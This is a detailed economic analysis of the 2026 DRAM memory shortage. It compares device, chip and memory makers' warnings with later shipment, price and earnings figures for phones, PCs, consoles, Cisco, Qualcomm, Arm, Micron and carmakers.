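Most phone and computer makers had thinner margins than Apple when the shortage began. Mochizuki named eight other device makers that expected trouble, including the computer makers Lenovo and Dell, the phone makers Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo and Transsion, and the console makers Sony and Nintendo. Bloomberg counted a "dozen other major corporations" alongside Tesla and Apple but did not list them all. The article mentions more than a dozen companies in connection with the shortage, including a supplier of chip-making equipment and a small builder of gaming PCs, so readers cannot tell which twelve Bloomberg meant.

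The evidence for the eight warnings varies. Lenovo's chief executive, Yang Yuanqing, spoke on the record on 12 February, after the company published its earnings. He called the imbalance between supply and demand "structural" and expected it to last at least until the end of the year. Bloomberg reported that Dell, Samsung and Xiaomi had told consumers to expect higher prices, but it did not quote them or say when they had done so. The Chinese outlet Jiemian reported that Xiaomi, Oppo and Transsion were cutting their shipment targets, and none of the three companies responded to Bloomberg. For Sony and Nintendo, Bloomberg relied on unnamed people who knew the companies' plans.

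Even the public statements call for some caution, because a company that sells computers gains if customers hurry to buy before a price rise. Samsung, which is also the world's largest maker of DRAM, gains in both businesses.

| Company | Date (2026) | Warning | Source | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenovo | 12 February | Shortage to last at least through 2026 | Chief executive, on the record | Correct: memory prices still rising in December |
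| Dell | By 16 February | Higher prices | Company, not quoted | PC prices rose across the market |
| Samsung (devices) | By 16 February | Higher prices | Company, not quoted | Gained share of a shrinking phone market |
| Xiaomi | By 16 February | Higher prices, fewer phones | Company on prices, Jiemian on volume | Raised prices; shipments fell faster in the third quarter |
| Oppo | By 16 February | Forecast cut by up to 20% | Jiemian | Shipments fell faster in the third quarter |
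| Transsion | By 16 February | Fewer phones | Jiemian | Steep fall expected in Africa, a main market |
| Sony | 16 February | Next PlayStation in 2028 or 2029 | Unnamed people | Too early to judge |
| Nintendo | 16 February | Higher Switch 2 price in 2026 | Unnamed people | Confirmed on 8 May |

### Why cheap phones suffer most

Counterpoint Research estimated in February that DRAM could go from 10% to as much as 30% of a cheap phone's bill of materials (the total cost of its parts). If the other parts cost the same as before, the memory price would have to nearly quadruple for DRAM to reach 30%, because a higher memory price also raises the total. Suppose a phone's parts cost $100, including $10 of DRAM. For DRAM to reach 30%, the other $90 of parts must be 70% of the total. The total is then $90 ÷ 0.7, or about $128.60, of which DRAM is about $38.60.

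| | DRAM | Other parts | Total | DRAM's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | $10 | $90 | $100 | 10% |
| DRAM price triples | $30 | $90 | $120 | 25% |
| Counterpoint's upper estimate | $38.60 | $90 | $128.60 | 30% |
| DRAM price rises by 350% | $45 | $90 | $135 | 33% |

The last row uses a figure from IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026), which reported in October that memory costs had risen about 350% in a year. If the DRAM in cheap phones rose that much, Counterpoint's upper estimate became too low within eight months, at least for makers that kept the same amount of memory. IDC also said other important components were expensive, so the $90 had probably risen too.

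Cheap phones are worse off partly because their makers have thinner profit margins. In the example of a $1,000 iPhone in the discussion of Apple's margins, DRAM also made up 10% of the cost, $60 out of $600. If the price of DRAM rises by 350%, bringing that $60 to $270, the phone costs $810 to make and Apple still earns $190 on it at the old price. Suppose the maker of the cheap phone sells it to shops for $115. The same increase turns its $15 profit into a $20 loss. To earn $15 again, it has to charge $150, which is 30% more, and its customers are the least able to pay. Apple could restore its full $400 profit by raising the price 21%, or accept a smaller profit and raise the price by less.

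In February, IDC's Popal and Jeronimo (2026) called phones under $100, a segment of 171 million devices, "permanently uneconomical". They expected memory prices to stabilise by mid-2027, but not to return to their old level. The mid-2027 date now looks too hopeful, which strengthens the case that the cheapest phones are uneconomical.

The damage also depends on where a company sells. In May, IDC (2026) forecast that phone shipments would fall 23% in the Middle East and Africa in 2026, but only 6.3% in North America, where 60% of the phones shipped in the first quarter cost more than $800. Transsion sells many of its phones in Africa, so it had more reason to cut its targets than almost any other phone maker. The forecast covers the whole region and doesn't show how Transsion did.

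### Fewer phones at higher prices

IDC revised its forecast for 2026 several times as memory prices rose. The table shows its forecast of 2 December, its February figures from IDC (2026) and Popal and Jeronimo, and those in Popal, Jeronimo and Reith (2026), in *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*. The last two revenue figures are calculated from IDC's shipments and prices.

| IDC's forecast for 2026 | Phone shipments | Average phone price | Phone revenue |
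|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | −12.9% | $523 (+14%) | −0.5% |
| 26 August | −16.7% | $581 (+27.6%) | about +6% |
| 2 December | −14.0% | about $585 (+28.7%) | about +11% |

The December forecast is for 1.09 billion phones in 2026, down from about 1.27 billion in 2025, according to 凤凰网's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026). Counterpoint, which counts phones separately, forecast almost the same fall, 13.9%, as reported on 25 November in IANS's *Global smartphone shipments projected to fall 14 pc in 2026* (2026). The two firms differ more on 2027, when Counterpoint expects a further fall of 6% and IDC expects one of 12.6%.

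People will have spent about 11% more on 14% fewer phones. In February IDC had expected phone revenue to stay almost level. It was roughly right about the number of phones, but it expected only half the increase in the average price. Phone makers had to pay much of the extra revenue to their suppliers.

The average price of phones overstates the rise in the price of a typical phone, because it also goes up when cheap phones make up less of the market. Makers shipped 533 million phones under $200 in 2025, or 42% of the market. IDC now expects about 180 million in 2027, or 19% of a smaller market, according to GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026). If these phones cost $150 on average, all other phones averaged about $676 in 2025. With the 2027 mix of phones and no change in either price, the overall average would rise from $455 to about $577,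 which is a little over half of the increase IDC forecasts, from $455 to $682.

This calculation somewhat overstates the effect of the mix, because a phone whose price rises from $180 to $220 also leaves the cheap group. Still, someone who always buys a $700 phone faces a smaller increase than IDC's average suggests, and a buyer with only $150 may find nothing suitable.

IDC's forecast for 2026 improved by about 34 million phones between August and December, even though its forecast for 2027 fell by 72 million. A likely reason is that makers shipped phones early. IDC noted in October that some had raised their production plans because they expected components to be harder to get in 2027, and it warned that unsold stock could build up. Shipments include phones that consumers have not bought yet. 凤凰网 reported that sales to consumers in China during the Double 11 shopping festival in November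 were 22% lower than a year earlier. If makers did ship early, nearly half of the cut for 2027 comes from phones that they moved into 2026.

### Who lost sales

IDC found that smartphone shipments in the third quarter fell 22% from a year earlier, to 255.3 million, the steepest quarterly decline it has recorded. Counterpoint estimated a 20% fall and found that only Apple and Samsung gained market share, according to *Memory chip costs drive smartphone shipments to 14-year low* (Rojas, 2026). IDC also reported gains for those two, and worsening declines at the Chinese makers Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo.

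Samsung's phone business had also warned of higher prices, but it sells many expensive phones and belongs to a company that makes memory. The group still gives up income on each chip it puts in a Galaxy phone, because it could have sold that chip to another company at the market price. Its advantage is therefore more likely to be security of supply than cheaper memory. IDC listed security of supply among the strengths of the companies that were gaining share.

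Jiemian's figure for Oppo seemed extreme in February but ordinary by December. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) gives IDC's estimate that Android phone shipments fell by 21.4% in 2026. Because Samsung did better than the market, many other Android makers must have had larger falls. The comparison isn't exact, since Oppo was reportedly cutting a forecast, which may have been higher or lower than its 2025 shipments. But the later figures make Jiemian's report more credible, even though Oppo did not confirm it.

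IDC's figures also imply that sales of Android phones fell by about 213 million in 2026, while total phone sales fell by about 177 million. Sales of phones with other operating systems must therefore have risen by about 36 million. Part of that increase came from the iPhone, and part probably came from Huawei's move from Android to its own HarmonyOS, which changed how its phones were classified without adding sales.

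Xiaomi raised the prices of several phones in 2026, as Gangwar notes. Its two warnings are connected, because a company that expects to charge more should also expect to sell less. According to IDC's Francisco Jeronimo, Chinese makers had to choose between protecting margins and defending volume.

Phone makers' troubles came mainly from the cost of memory and only partly from an inability to get it. Counterpoint found that component shortages disrupted shipments in the third quarter. In October, TrendForce reported that chip makers were still moving capacity to servers, which kept phone makers' DRAM allocations tight (蘇, 2026, *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*). But some phone makers increased their production plans that autumn, which they could not have done without memory. IDC put more weight on customers keeping their old phones longer because new ones had become too expensive. Phone memory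 supply could be a bigger obstacle in 2027, when makers expect less of it.

### Computers

In February, IDC forecast that PC shipments would fall 11.3% in 2026. In December, it expected a slightly larger fall of 13.9%, to 255 million machines, and a further fall in 2027 to 227 million, the fewest since 2005.

In early 2026 IDC also expected the PC market to grow by 1.6% in value, to $274 billion, Tom's Hardware reported. With the 11.3% fall in units, that implies an average price about 14.5% higher than in 2025. The true figure is probably larger, because IDC made the estimate before most of the year's memory price rises and has since doubled its estimate of the increase in phone prices. IDC expects PC prices to rise by another 15.7% in 2027.

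Yang was right that the shortage would last through 2026, and he did not exaggerate in his statement. Lenovo and Dell had an advantage over smaller competitors. IDC expected the largest makers to gain market share in 2026, according to iTiger's *IDC Forecasts 11.3% Drop in Global PC Shipments for 2026*. Neither the market totals nor the forecast shows how much Lenovo or Dell gained or lost.

A manager at an unnamed laptop maker told Bloomberg that Samsung had begun to review its memory supply contracts about once a quarter, instead of once a year. A laptop may stay on sale for a year. If its memory contract changes every three months, the maker cannot know at launch what later units will cost to build. It can add a safety margin to the launch price or raise the price later.

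Shoppers felt the increase late, because PC makers had built up stocks of finished computers in the first half of the year. TrendForce expected laptops on sale in the fourth quarter to contain more of the expensive parts, which would hurt sales. In December, IDC pointed to laptops with 16 gigabytes of memory still selling for under $500 and said the holiday season might be the last chance to buy a mainstream laptop at a budget price. IDC sells forecasts to computer makers and has less reason than they do to hurry shoppers, but its advice could still have that effect.

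Small sellers noticed the shortage first, since they hold less stock and buy at spot prices. Bloomberg found the usually busy stalls of Sunin Plaza, a Seoul market for people who build their own computers, almost silent. Falcon Northwest, which sells expensive custom PCs, was still making sales, although its average price had risen about 23% in 2025. Its customers can probably bear that better than most. Steinar Sønsteby, who runs the Norwegian IT company Atea, told analysts in February that the company was dealing with the situation "hour by hour and day by day". These are anecdotes, but they fit the pattern of prices in late 2025.

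### Consoles

Bloomberg's unnamed sources were right about Nintendo, which announced higher prices for the Switch 2 on 8 May, less than three months after the report. The price rose from ¥49,980 to ¥59,980 in Japan on 25 May and from $449.99 to $499.99 in the United States on 1 September, according to PC Gamer's *Nintendo is raising the price of the Switch 2 later this year*. Full Cleared pointed out that the Switch 2 was still the cheapest console of the current generation after the increases.

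Nintendo blamed "various changes in market conditions" that it expected to last, without singling out memory. Memory costs were very likely one of them, but they can't fully explain the price increase. The console's price rose by 20% in Japan and only about 6% in Europe, although its chips cost Nintendo the same for both markets. Exchange rates and the low original price in Japan probably account for much of the difference.

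Along with the price rise, Nintendo forecast that it would sell 16.5 million Switch 2 consoles in the year to March 2027, 16.9% fewer than the year before, as Moneywise reported. It also expected net profit to fall by 27%, to 310 billion yen, according to Quartz (2026). Its shares fell 8.4%.

Nintendo sold 6.49 million Switch 2 consoles from April to September 2026, 37% fewer than in the same months of 2025, according to Gamereactor's *Nintendo earnings* (2026). The drop is weak evidence about the effect of the price rise, because the 2025 figure includes the rush at the console's launch in June, and American buyers paid the old price for five of the six months in 2026. Nintendo sold about 3.8 million consoles from April to June and 2.67 million from July to September, so if many Americans rushed to buy in August, before the price rose, the quarterly total doesn't show it.

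The second half of the fiscal year will be a better test. Kleffmann (2026) reported in *Nintendo (H1 FY27)* that Nintendo kept its outlook of 16.5 million consoles unchanged in November. To reach it, Nintendo has to sell about 10 million between October and March, compared with roughly 9.6 million in the same months a year earlier. It therefore expects to sell slightly more Switch 2 consoles at the higher price than it did at the lower one. This target is ambitious but possible, since new games can affect sales more than a $50 price increase.

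Memory costs had not yet hurt Nintendo's overall profit. Operating profit rose 49.1% in the half year, to 216.5 billion yen, although revenue fell. Software made up more of the sales, and Nintendo received a refund of American tariffs. *No, Nintendo Did Not Rule Out Future Switch 2 Price Hikes* (Lilly, 2026) reports that the company's president, Shuntaro Furukawa, said in November that it would hold prices as far as possible. Nintendo had bought materials in advance, including memory, and would absorb some of the cost, but Furukawa didn't rule out another price increase. *Nintendo eager to avoid Switch 2 price hike* (Kerr, 2026) reports the company's position that it can hold prices if manufacturing costs rise by a "moderate amount", which leaves Nintendo free to decide what counts as moderate.

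It is still unclear whether the memory shortage will delay Sony's next PlayStation. Bloomberg's sources said only that Sony was considering a delay to 2028 or even 2029, and the company may have changed its mind since, so a launch in either year would not prove that memory was the cause. The Nintendo report was accurate, which makes the Sony report slightly more credible, although the two may have come from different people.

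A delay would make commercial sense. Console makers choose the hardware several years ahead and then sell the same machine for a long time. Assuming the next PlayStation has 32 gigabytes of memory, every $5 increase in the price per gigabyte would add $160 to the cost of each console. Sony would have to charge much more at launch or lose money on every console until memory became cheaper. IDC expects the shortage to ease only in the second half of 2028, which fits the dates Bloomberg reported.

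### How makers coped

Besides raising prices, makers reduced the memory in their devices. Early in the year, IDC gave the example of a phone that used to have 12 gigabytes of DRAM and 256 gigabytes of storage, and now has 8 and 128 at the same price. The average selling price doesn't reflect such cuts. They also offset only part of the increase in memory costs. If the price of DRAM has risen by 350%, 8 gigabytes costs three times as much as 12 gigabytes did before. Makers of cheap phones can cut even less, because a phone that starts with 4 gigabytes can't lose much memory before ordinary apps run badly on it.

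PC brands made similar cuts, putting smaller drives in their mainstream models to reduce the cost of parts, according to TrendForce findings reported in Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026).

Some makers looked for older or cheaper kinds of memory. In February, Counterpoint saw phone makers turning to cheaper chips, and by October some PC brands were considering GDDR6, the previous generation of graphics memory. But 蘇 reports that memory makers were cutting GDDR6 production and gradually leaving that market. A PC brand that switches to GDDR6 may save money for a few months, but GDDR6 may then become scarcer than the memory it replaced. This risk was already clear in 2025, when DDR4 prices jumped.

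Stockpiling worked better for companies that could afford it. Nintendo's early purchases helped it keep the Switch 2's price steady through the autumn. PC makers were still buying DRAM aggressively in October, despite weakening sales, because they expected less to be available in 2027. Their buying helped keep DRAM prices high for everyone else, including smaller PC makers. Phone makers instead used up their stocks of storage chips and ordered only enough to stay on good terms with their suppliers.

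Counterpoint reported in November that phone makers were also withdrawing some of their cheapest, low-margin models and concentrating on fewer phones and their most important markets. Several contract manufacturers, which assemble phones for other brands, were reducing capacity after the big Android companies cut their orders.

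## Warnings from network, chip and memory companies

Several of the companies in Bloomberg's report sell little or nothing directly to consumers. Cisco and Arista buy memory for network equipment, and Atea supplies computers to other organisations. Qualcomm and Arm provide the processors and processor designs inside phones, so they lose business when phone makers can't afford or obtain memory. Micron and the equipment maker Lam Research also warned about the shortage, but they were profiting from it.

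### Cisco, Arista and Atea

Cisco's switches and routers, which carry data around offices and data centres, contain memory. On 11 February Cisco (2026) reported record revenue of $15.3 billion for the quarter to 24 January, up 10% from a year earlier. Its adjusted gross margin, which leaves out costs such as staff share awards, fell from 68.7% to 67.5%. Cisco forecast a further fall, to between 65.5% and 66.5%, for the quarter to April.

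Cisco's quarterly gross margin was below analysts' estimates, and its shares fell 7% in after-hours trading, according to Reuters' *Cisco posts quarterly gross margin below estimates, shares fall* (2026). The next day they were down by as much as 12%, according to juliachencoding's blog post *Cisco (CSCO) stock* (2026). A personal blog is a weak source for the exact figure, but the figure is consistent with Bloomberg's report that Cisco's shares had their worst loss in nearly four years.

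The 12% fall in Cisco's share price was very large compared with the cost the company had forecast. On revenue of $15.5 billion, the middle of Cisco's forecast, a gross margin 1.5 points lower means about $230 million less gross profit in a quarter, or roughly $750 million a year after tax. At $76 a share, the average price Cisco paid that quarter to buy back its own stock, the company was worth about $300 billion, so a 12% fall equals about $36 billion. For memory alone to justify the fall, investors would have had to expect the extra cost to last nearly 50 years or become much larger.

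UC Today's *Cisco's AI Paradox* (2026) gives another reason. Investors had hoped for a much stronger forecast of AI sales, but Cisco's forecast only matched analysts' estimates. Cisco also expected some of its AI revenue to arrive a year later than investors wanted. Memory was probably the worst news in the results, but Bloomberg's account leaves out the disappointment over AI.

Cisco's finance chief, Mark Patterson, acknowledged the pressure from memory prices, and the company announced price increases to offset it, though such increases take time to have an effect. Cisco had also built up its inventories by 24% in the six months to January, to $3.9 billion, but it did not report how much of that was memory.

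By May the outlook was better. Cisco (2026) again forecast a gross margin of 65.5% to 66.5%, now for the quarter to July, so it did not expect memory to reduce its margin further. It forecast revenue of $16.7 billion to $16.9 billion and adjusted earnings of $1.16 to $1.18 a share for that quarter. Its February forecasts for the year and for the April quarter had implied only about $15.7 billion and $1.07. At the midpoint of the May forecasts, gross profit would be about $700 million higher than in the January quarter, despite the lower margin. Memory did make Cisco's products less profitable, but Bloomberg's description of a "weak profit outlook" was too pessimistic.

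Cisco also benefits from the data-centre construction that makes its memory expensive. The largest cloud companies ordered $2.1 billion of AI equipment from it in the January quarter. These orders are not yet revenue, but they are worth about nine times the $230 million of gross profit that Cisco stood to lose from its lower margin.

Arista, which makes switches for data centres, is in a similar position. Its chief executive, Jayshree Ullal, told analysts in February that memory was "the new gold" and that the situation would "favor those who planned and those who can spend the money for it", Mochizuki reported. Her remark refers to both high prices and rationing, which companies can reduce by ordering early. Arista also had an interest in persuading investors that it had planned ahead.

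Atea has less control over the cost of what it sells, because it mostly resells other companies' equipment. Suppose it offers a city council laptops at $900 each, expecting to pay $850. If the manufacturer raises its price by $60 before the council accepts, Atea must either lose $10 on every laptop or withdraw the offer. A reseller can protect itself by limiting its offers to a few days, which would explain why Atea's chief executive, Steinar Sønsteby, described handling the problem hour by hour.

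### Qualcomm and the processors that phones no longer needed

Economists call two goods complements if a higher price for one reduces demand for the other. Processors and memory are unusually strict complements because a phone needs both, and more of one cannot replace the other. A phone maker with 100 processors but only enough memory for 80 phones can build 80 phones. It will then buy fewer processors, and Qualcomm can't win back those sales by cutting its price because the phone maker has no use for the extra chips.

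A cheaper processor does help when memory is available but expensive. If the memory for a phone costs $40 more, Qualcomm could cut the processor's price by $40 and leave the phone's total cost unchanged. Qualcomm would then bear the increase itself, and it has little reason to do so if most buyers of expensive phones will accept a higher price.

In early February Qualcomm forecast about $6 billion of revenue from phone chips for the quarter to March. Analysts had expected $6.85 billion, according to Bajwa and Nellis. Qualcomm's chief executive, Cristiano Amon, argued that phone makers would save their memory for their most profitable models, which are the most likely to contain Qualcomm's chips. To use invented numbers, suppose one phone earns $300 and has 12 gigabytes of memory, while another earns $12 and has 4 gigabytes. The first earns $25 per gigabyte and the second $3, so a maker with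 too little memory for both would earn more by giving priority to the first.

Qualcomm's *FY2026 2nd Quarter Earnings Release* shows that the forecast was almost exact. Sales weakened further in the next two quarters, according to Qualcomm (2026) and EconoTimes' *Qualcomm Handset Revenue Falls 26% in Fiscal Fourth Quarter* (2026).

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue from phone chips | Change on a year earlier | Revenue from car chips |
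|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $6.02 billion | −13% | $1.33 billion |
| April to June | $5.09 billion | −20% | $1.59 billion |
| July to September | $5.14 billion | −26% | $1.99 billion |

Amon's argument held up less well than the forecast. If expensive phones had protected Qualcomm, its phone revenue should have fallen by a smaller percentage than phone shipments. In the third quarter its phone revenue fell by 26%, while IDC counted 22% fewer phones shipped.

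The comparison is somewhat unfair to Amon, because Apple is replacing Qualcomm's modems, the chips that connect a phone to the mobile network, with its own. Qualcomm's annual filing lists this as a significant risk. Apple already used its own modems in some phones, so part of the lost revenue was unrelated to memory. Qualcomm did not publish how much revenue it lost to each cause.

According to EconoTimes, Qualcomm's filing links the availability and price of memory to some large customers cutting both planned production and inventory. When phone makers run down their inventory, a chip supplier's sales fall faster than phone production. For example, a maker might build 100 phones a quarter and keep 50 processors in reserve. If it cuts production to 80 phones and its reserve to 40 processors, it uses 80 processors that quarter but buys only 70. Its production falls by 20%, while Qualcomm's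 sales to it fall by 30%. Once the reserve reaches its new level, the maker's purchases rise to 80 processors a quarter, even if it still builds only 80 phones.

This may explain why Amon said in November that shipments of Chinese Android phones had reached their low point, as 金融界's *高通第四财季非GAAP营收超预期，手机芯片收入降26%，下一财季每股收益指引中值低于预期* (2026) reported. IDC expects the whole phone market to shrink by another 12.6% in 2027. Amon could be right about the coming months if customers have finished reducing their stocks, and IDC could still be right about the year. But Amon also had a reason to reassure investors, because Qualcomm's phone chip revenue had fallen 26%.

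In July, Qualcomm said its own costs had also risen for many inputs, including memory, wafers, testing and packaging. Pre-tax profit in its chip business fell from 30% of revenue to 26% in the June quarter. Qualcomm raised its prices, but expects the full benefit only in the second half of its 2027 fiscal year.

*Qualcomm to see 2026 revenue drop*, a February analysis for S&P Global (Sharma and Ansari, 2026), reported that analysts expected lower sales and earnings for the fiscal year. Revenue fell only 3%, to $43.1 billion, according to Telecompaper's *Qualcomm Q4 revenues fall 8% as shift away from smartphones takes time*. Higher car revenue offset much of the decline in phone revenue. In the September quarter, Qualcomm's phone revenue was about $1.8 billion lower than a year earlier, and its car revenue was about $0.9 billion higher.

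### Arm's much milder warning

Bloomberg reported that Qualcomm and Arm "both warned of more fallout ahead", which is misleading about Arm. Arm designs processors and collects a royalty on each chip that uses its designs, so it also loses income when customers make fewer phones. But in Arm's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) on 4 February, its finance chief, Jason Child, said the company was "not too concerned" about the effect on royalties.

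Child estimated that a 20% fall in phone volumes would reduce Arm's smartphone royalties by 2% to 4% and its total royalties by 1%, or perhaps 2%. He expected phone makers to cut their cheapest models, which use older Arm designs with much lower royalties. His estimate implies that each of these phones brings in between a tenth and a fifth of the average smartphone royalty.

The second step of the estimate is also plausible. Smartphones brought in about 40% to 45% of Arm's revenue, according to Dolphin Research's *ARM (Trans)* (2026). If their share of royalties was similar, a loss of 2% to 4% on smartphones would be 0.8% to 1.8% of total royalties. If the cuts had fallen evenly on cheap and expensive phones, the total loss would have been 8% to 9%.

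The cheapest phones lost the most sales in 2026, as Child expected, but Qualcomm's results suggest that expensive Android phones also lost sales. Child told analysts that the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek expected phone volumes to fall by around 15%, close to the 14% that IDC now estimates for 2026. Chip designers receive orders before the phones are made, which may be why MediaTek had a good estimate so early in the year.

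Arm forecast revenue of about $1.47 billion for the quarter ending in March, 18% more than a year earlier. It expected royalty growth to slow from 27% to the low teens. According to Dolphin Research's summary of the call, the slowdown is mainly due to seasonality and a strong quarter the year before, and only secondarily to memory.

Child also expected data-centre growth to more than make up for any loss on phones. Later results support this at least in part, as the AI construction that took memory from phone makers also brought Arm more royalties from servers. Arm's data-centre royalties more than doubled in the quarter from April to June, EconoTimes reported.

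### Micron, SK Hynix, Samsung and Lam Research

The companies that gained most from the shortage gave the strongest warnings. In December 2025 Manish Bhatia, Micron's head of operations, told Bloomberg that the shortage was "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in 25 years in the industry, in both size and expected duration. Lam Research sells the machines that chip makers use to build up and etch layers on a wafer. In February its chief executive, Tim Archer, said demand between then and the end of the decade would "overwhelm all other sources of demand".

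Bloomberg reported in February that Micron's revenue would probably more than double in its fiscal year to August, and that SK Hynix's sales, which had already more than doubled in 2024, would probably double again in 2026. Both forecasts now look low. According to Counterpoint, global DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier. Most of that revenue went to Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron.

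Higher prices explain most of that growth. If makers shipped about 20% more bits than a year earlier, as Micron had expected for 2026, revenue per bit rose to about 3.9 times as much (4.69 ÷ 1.2). This is an average across all DRAM, including HBM sold under earlier agreements. Most of the extra revenue is profit, because a chip costs about the same to make whether it sells for $10 or $39.

Micron, like other memory makers, has information about the market that outside analysts have to estimate. It sees its customers' orders months before the public sees any sales figures, and it knows how many chips it has in stock and how many its fabs will produce. Investors could also sue Micron if it knowingly gave them false information.

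However, a warning can raise the seller's prices. A laptop maker that believes memory will soon be unavailable orders early and accepts a higher price. Investors also pay more for shares in a company whose products they expect to stay scarce. A seller would not want to frighten its customers too much, since they may look for another supplier, as Apple did, or talk of making their own memory, as Musk did. But in early 2026 few customers could switch suppliers or start making memory quickly.

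Buyers' statements were a less useful check than usual on sellers' claims of a shortage in 2026. Buyers normally have reason to dispute such claims, but a company with falling margins also had reason to describe the shortage as severe, because it could blame the shortage for those margins. Prices and shipment counts from outside researchers are better evidence.

Contract prices nearly tripled by the spring and rose further after that, which supports Micron's account of the shortage's size. The crisis Bhatia described was real, though it is hard to prove that the shortage was the worst in exactly 25 years.

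Samsung's reported switch from yearly to quarterly contract reviews also suggests that it expected prices to keep rising, which they did. A seller that privately expected prices to fall would instead tie its customers to the high price for as long as possible.

Micron may even have underestimated the shortage. It settled its 2026 HBM prices in advance, so it could not charge more as other memory became more expensive. A company that foresaw the whole increase would have wanted to leave some of its output unpriced. This is only weak evidence, though, because HBM may normally be sold under fixed annual agreements.

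Claims about unmet demand deserve more suspicion. Micron said it could meet only half to two-thirds of some key customers' demand, while GF Securities put the whole market's gap at 4%. Both can be true if customers place the same order with several makers. Suppose a customer needs 100 chips and, expecting to receive only part of each order, asks Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron for 60 each. If each delivers 32, the customer gets 96 chips, 4% too few, but each maker has filled only 53% of its order.

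The example is exaggerated, since the real gap was probably wider than 4% and large customers have long relationships with their suppliers. But it shows how a maker can report its orders honestly and still give a false impression of the shortage. Micron can try to allow for duplicate orders, but it can't see what its customers have ordered from Samsung.

Archer's claim about the rest of the decade is the least reliable. Lam knows which machines chip makers have ordered, so it knows something about how many chips they will be able to make in a year or two, but it has little private knowledge of how much memory people will want in 2029. Lam also earns more if chip makers believe demand will last, because they then order more machines. If they order too many, the glut hurts them after Lam has already sold the equipment.

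### Carmakers

Counterpoint's MS Hwang saw signs of panic buying among carmakers in February 2026 and expected DRAM shortages to affect the industry throughout the year. Hwang named no company, and Mochizuki quoted no carmaker other than Tesla. Bloomberg's article gives no example of a car factory that had closed for lack of memory.

Qualcomm's results make widespread car factory closures later in the year unlikely. Its car-chip revenue rose 61% from a year earlier in the June quarter and 89% in the September quarter. If the memory shortage had stopped many assembly lines, carmakers would have needed fewer processors, just as phone makers did. This evidence is indirect, however. New cars use more expensive processors than old ones, and a carmaker that is panic buying memory may stock up on processors too. Some factories may also have lost production without affecting Qualcomm's total.

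Carmakers can usually outbid phone makers for memory. If the DRAM in a $30,000 car goes from $50 to $200, the car costs only 0.5% more to build. Their greater risk is that a supplier refuses to sell them enough at any price, because a car can't be finished if it lacks even one essential chip.

The pandemic shortage began when demand from people working at home rose suddenly, and it hit carmakers hardest. In 2026 the rival buyers were cloud companies with hundreds of billions of dollars to spend, and makers of cheap phones lost the most.

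## How long the shortage may last

Contract prices for conventional DRAM rose in every quarter of 2026, though by less each time. Most published figures are forecasts that TrendForce made around the start of the quarter. The table shows the change from the previous quarter and compares the forecasts with later results.

| Quarter of 2026 | Forecast, conventional DRAM | Forecast, all DRAM including HBM | Result |
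|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | +90 to 95% | – | Contract prices up 90 to 95% |
| April to June | +58 to 63% | – | Revenue up 59.5%, shipments slightly up |
| July to September | +13 to 18% | +8 to 13% | Revenue up 24.5% |
| October to December | +10 to 15% | +15 to 20% | Not yet known |

The first-quarter price rise was a record, according to Tom's Hardware's *DRAM prices predicted to jump 63% in Q2, NAND up to 75%* (2026). In earlier booms, quarterly rises peaked at about 35%, according to TrendForce in I-Connect007's *AI Architecture Evolution to Drive Memory Market to New Revenue Peak*. The second-quarter forecast, from TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026), seems to have been about right, judging by revenue. TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Revenue Rises 59.5% QoQ in 2Q26* (2026) reports that revenue rose 59.5% while makers shipped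 only modestly more bits than in the quarter before. If shipments grew by 3%, the average price of all DRAM rose by about 55%.

TrendForce's third-quarter forecast of an 8 to 13% rise for all DRAM was probably too low. 凤凰网 reported Counterpoint's finding that shipments grew by only about 4%, but did not make clear whether that was quarter on quarter or year on year. If it was quarter on quarter, revenue per bit rose by nearly 20%. Some of that increase came from Samsung shipping more of its expensive HBM4. Still, the forecast of 15 to 20% in Counterpoint Research's *Memory Price Tracker July 2026* (2026) looks more accurate.

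The two forecast columns differ because only one includes HBM. HBM contract prices fell in 2026, as TrendForce (2026) noted in its first-quarter review, so including HBM lowered the average for most of the year, but TrendForce expected it to raise the average in the fourth quarter.

If the fourth-quarter forecast is right, conventional DRAM will cost 3.7 to 4.3 times as much at the end of 2026 as it did a year earlier. The server module that rose from $450 to over $900 in the first quarter would then cost about $1,700 or more.

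### Where the figure of 40% comes from

Some reports cite TrendForce for a third-quarter rise of about 40%, more than twice TrendForce's own forecast. 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026), a Chinese news item of 21 October, gives rises of about 80% for the second quarter, 40% for the third and 20% for the fourth. But it describes TrendForce as citing press reports, so the numbers did not come from TrendForce's price survey. They most likely reached the Chinese press through TrendForce's news service, which summarises other outlets' stories and, by its own description, works independently of TrendForce's researchers.

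The series cannot be right as an average for the whole market. If prices had risen 40% while revenue rose 24.5%, shipments would have fallen 11%. The second quarter's 80% price rise would also have required an 11% fall in shipments, but TrendForce found that they grew.

The figures may describe one maker, but they don't match the reports about Samsung well. Saleem (2026), in *Samsung Is Increasing LPDDR And Commodity DRAM Prices By Over 20%*, put Samsung's price increases at 90% in the first quarter and 50 to 60% in the second, with more than 20% planned for the third. TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Raises 4Q DRAM Prices by Around 20% QoQ* (2026), a news item of 8 December, matches the Chinese series only for the fourth quarter. SK Hynix is a better candidate for the third quarter, since its DRAM revenue rose by 43.4% and its prices rose faster than Samsung's or Micron's.

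The 40% could also be the price increase for buyers without long-term agreements. If half of all memory had barely changed in price and the other half had gone up by 40%, the average price would have risen by about 20%, close to the increase implied by the revenue figures. That is a guess, and the origin of the 40% remains unexplained.

### Moving chips and holding them back

On 27 October, Han (2026) reported in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* that makers were restricting shipments. Industry sources expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30 to 50% for two or three quarters. If this forecast is applied to the whole market, it contradicts TrendForce, which expected total shipments to grow in the fourth quarter as makers added capacity.

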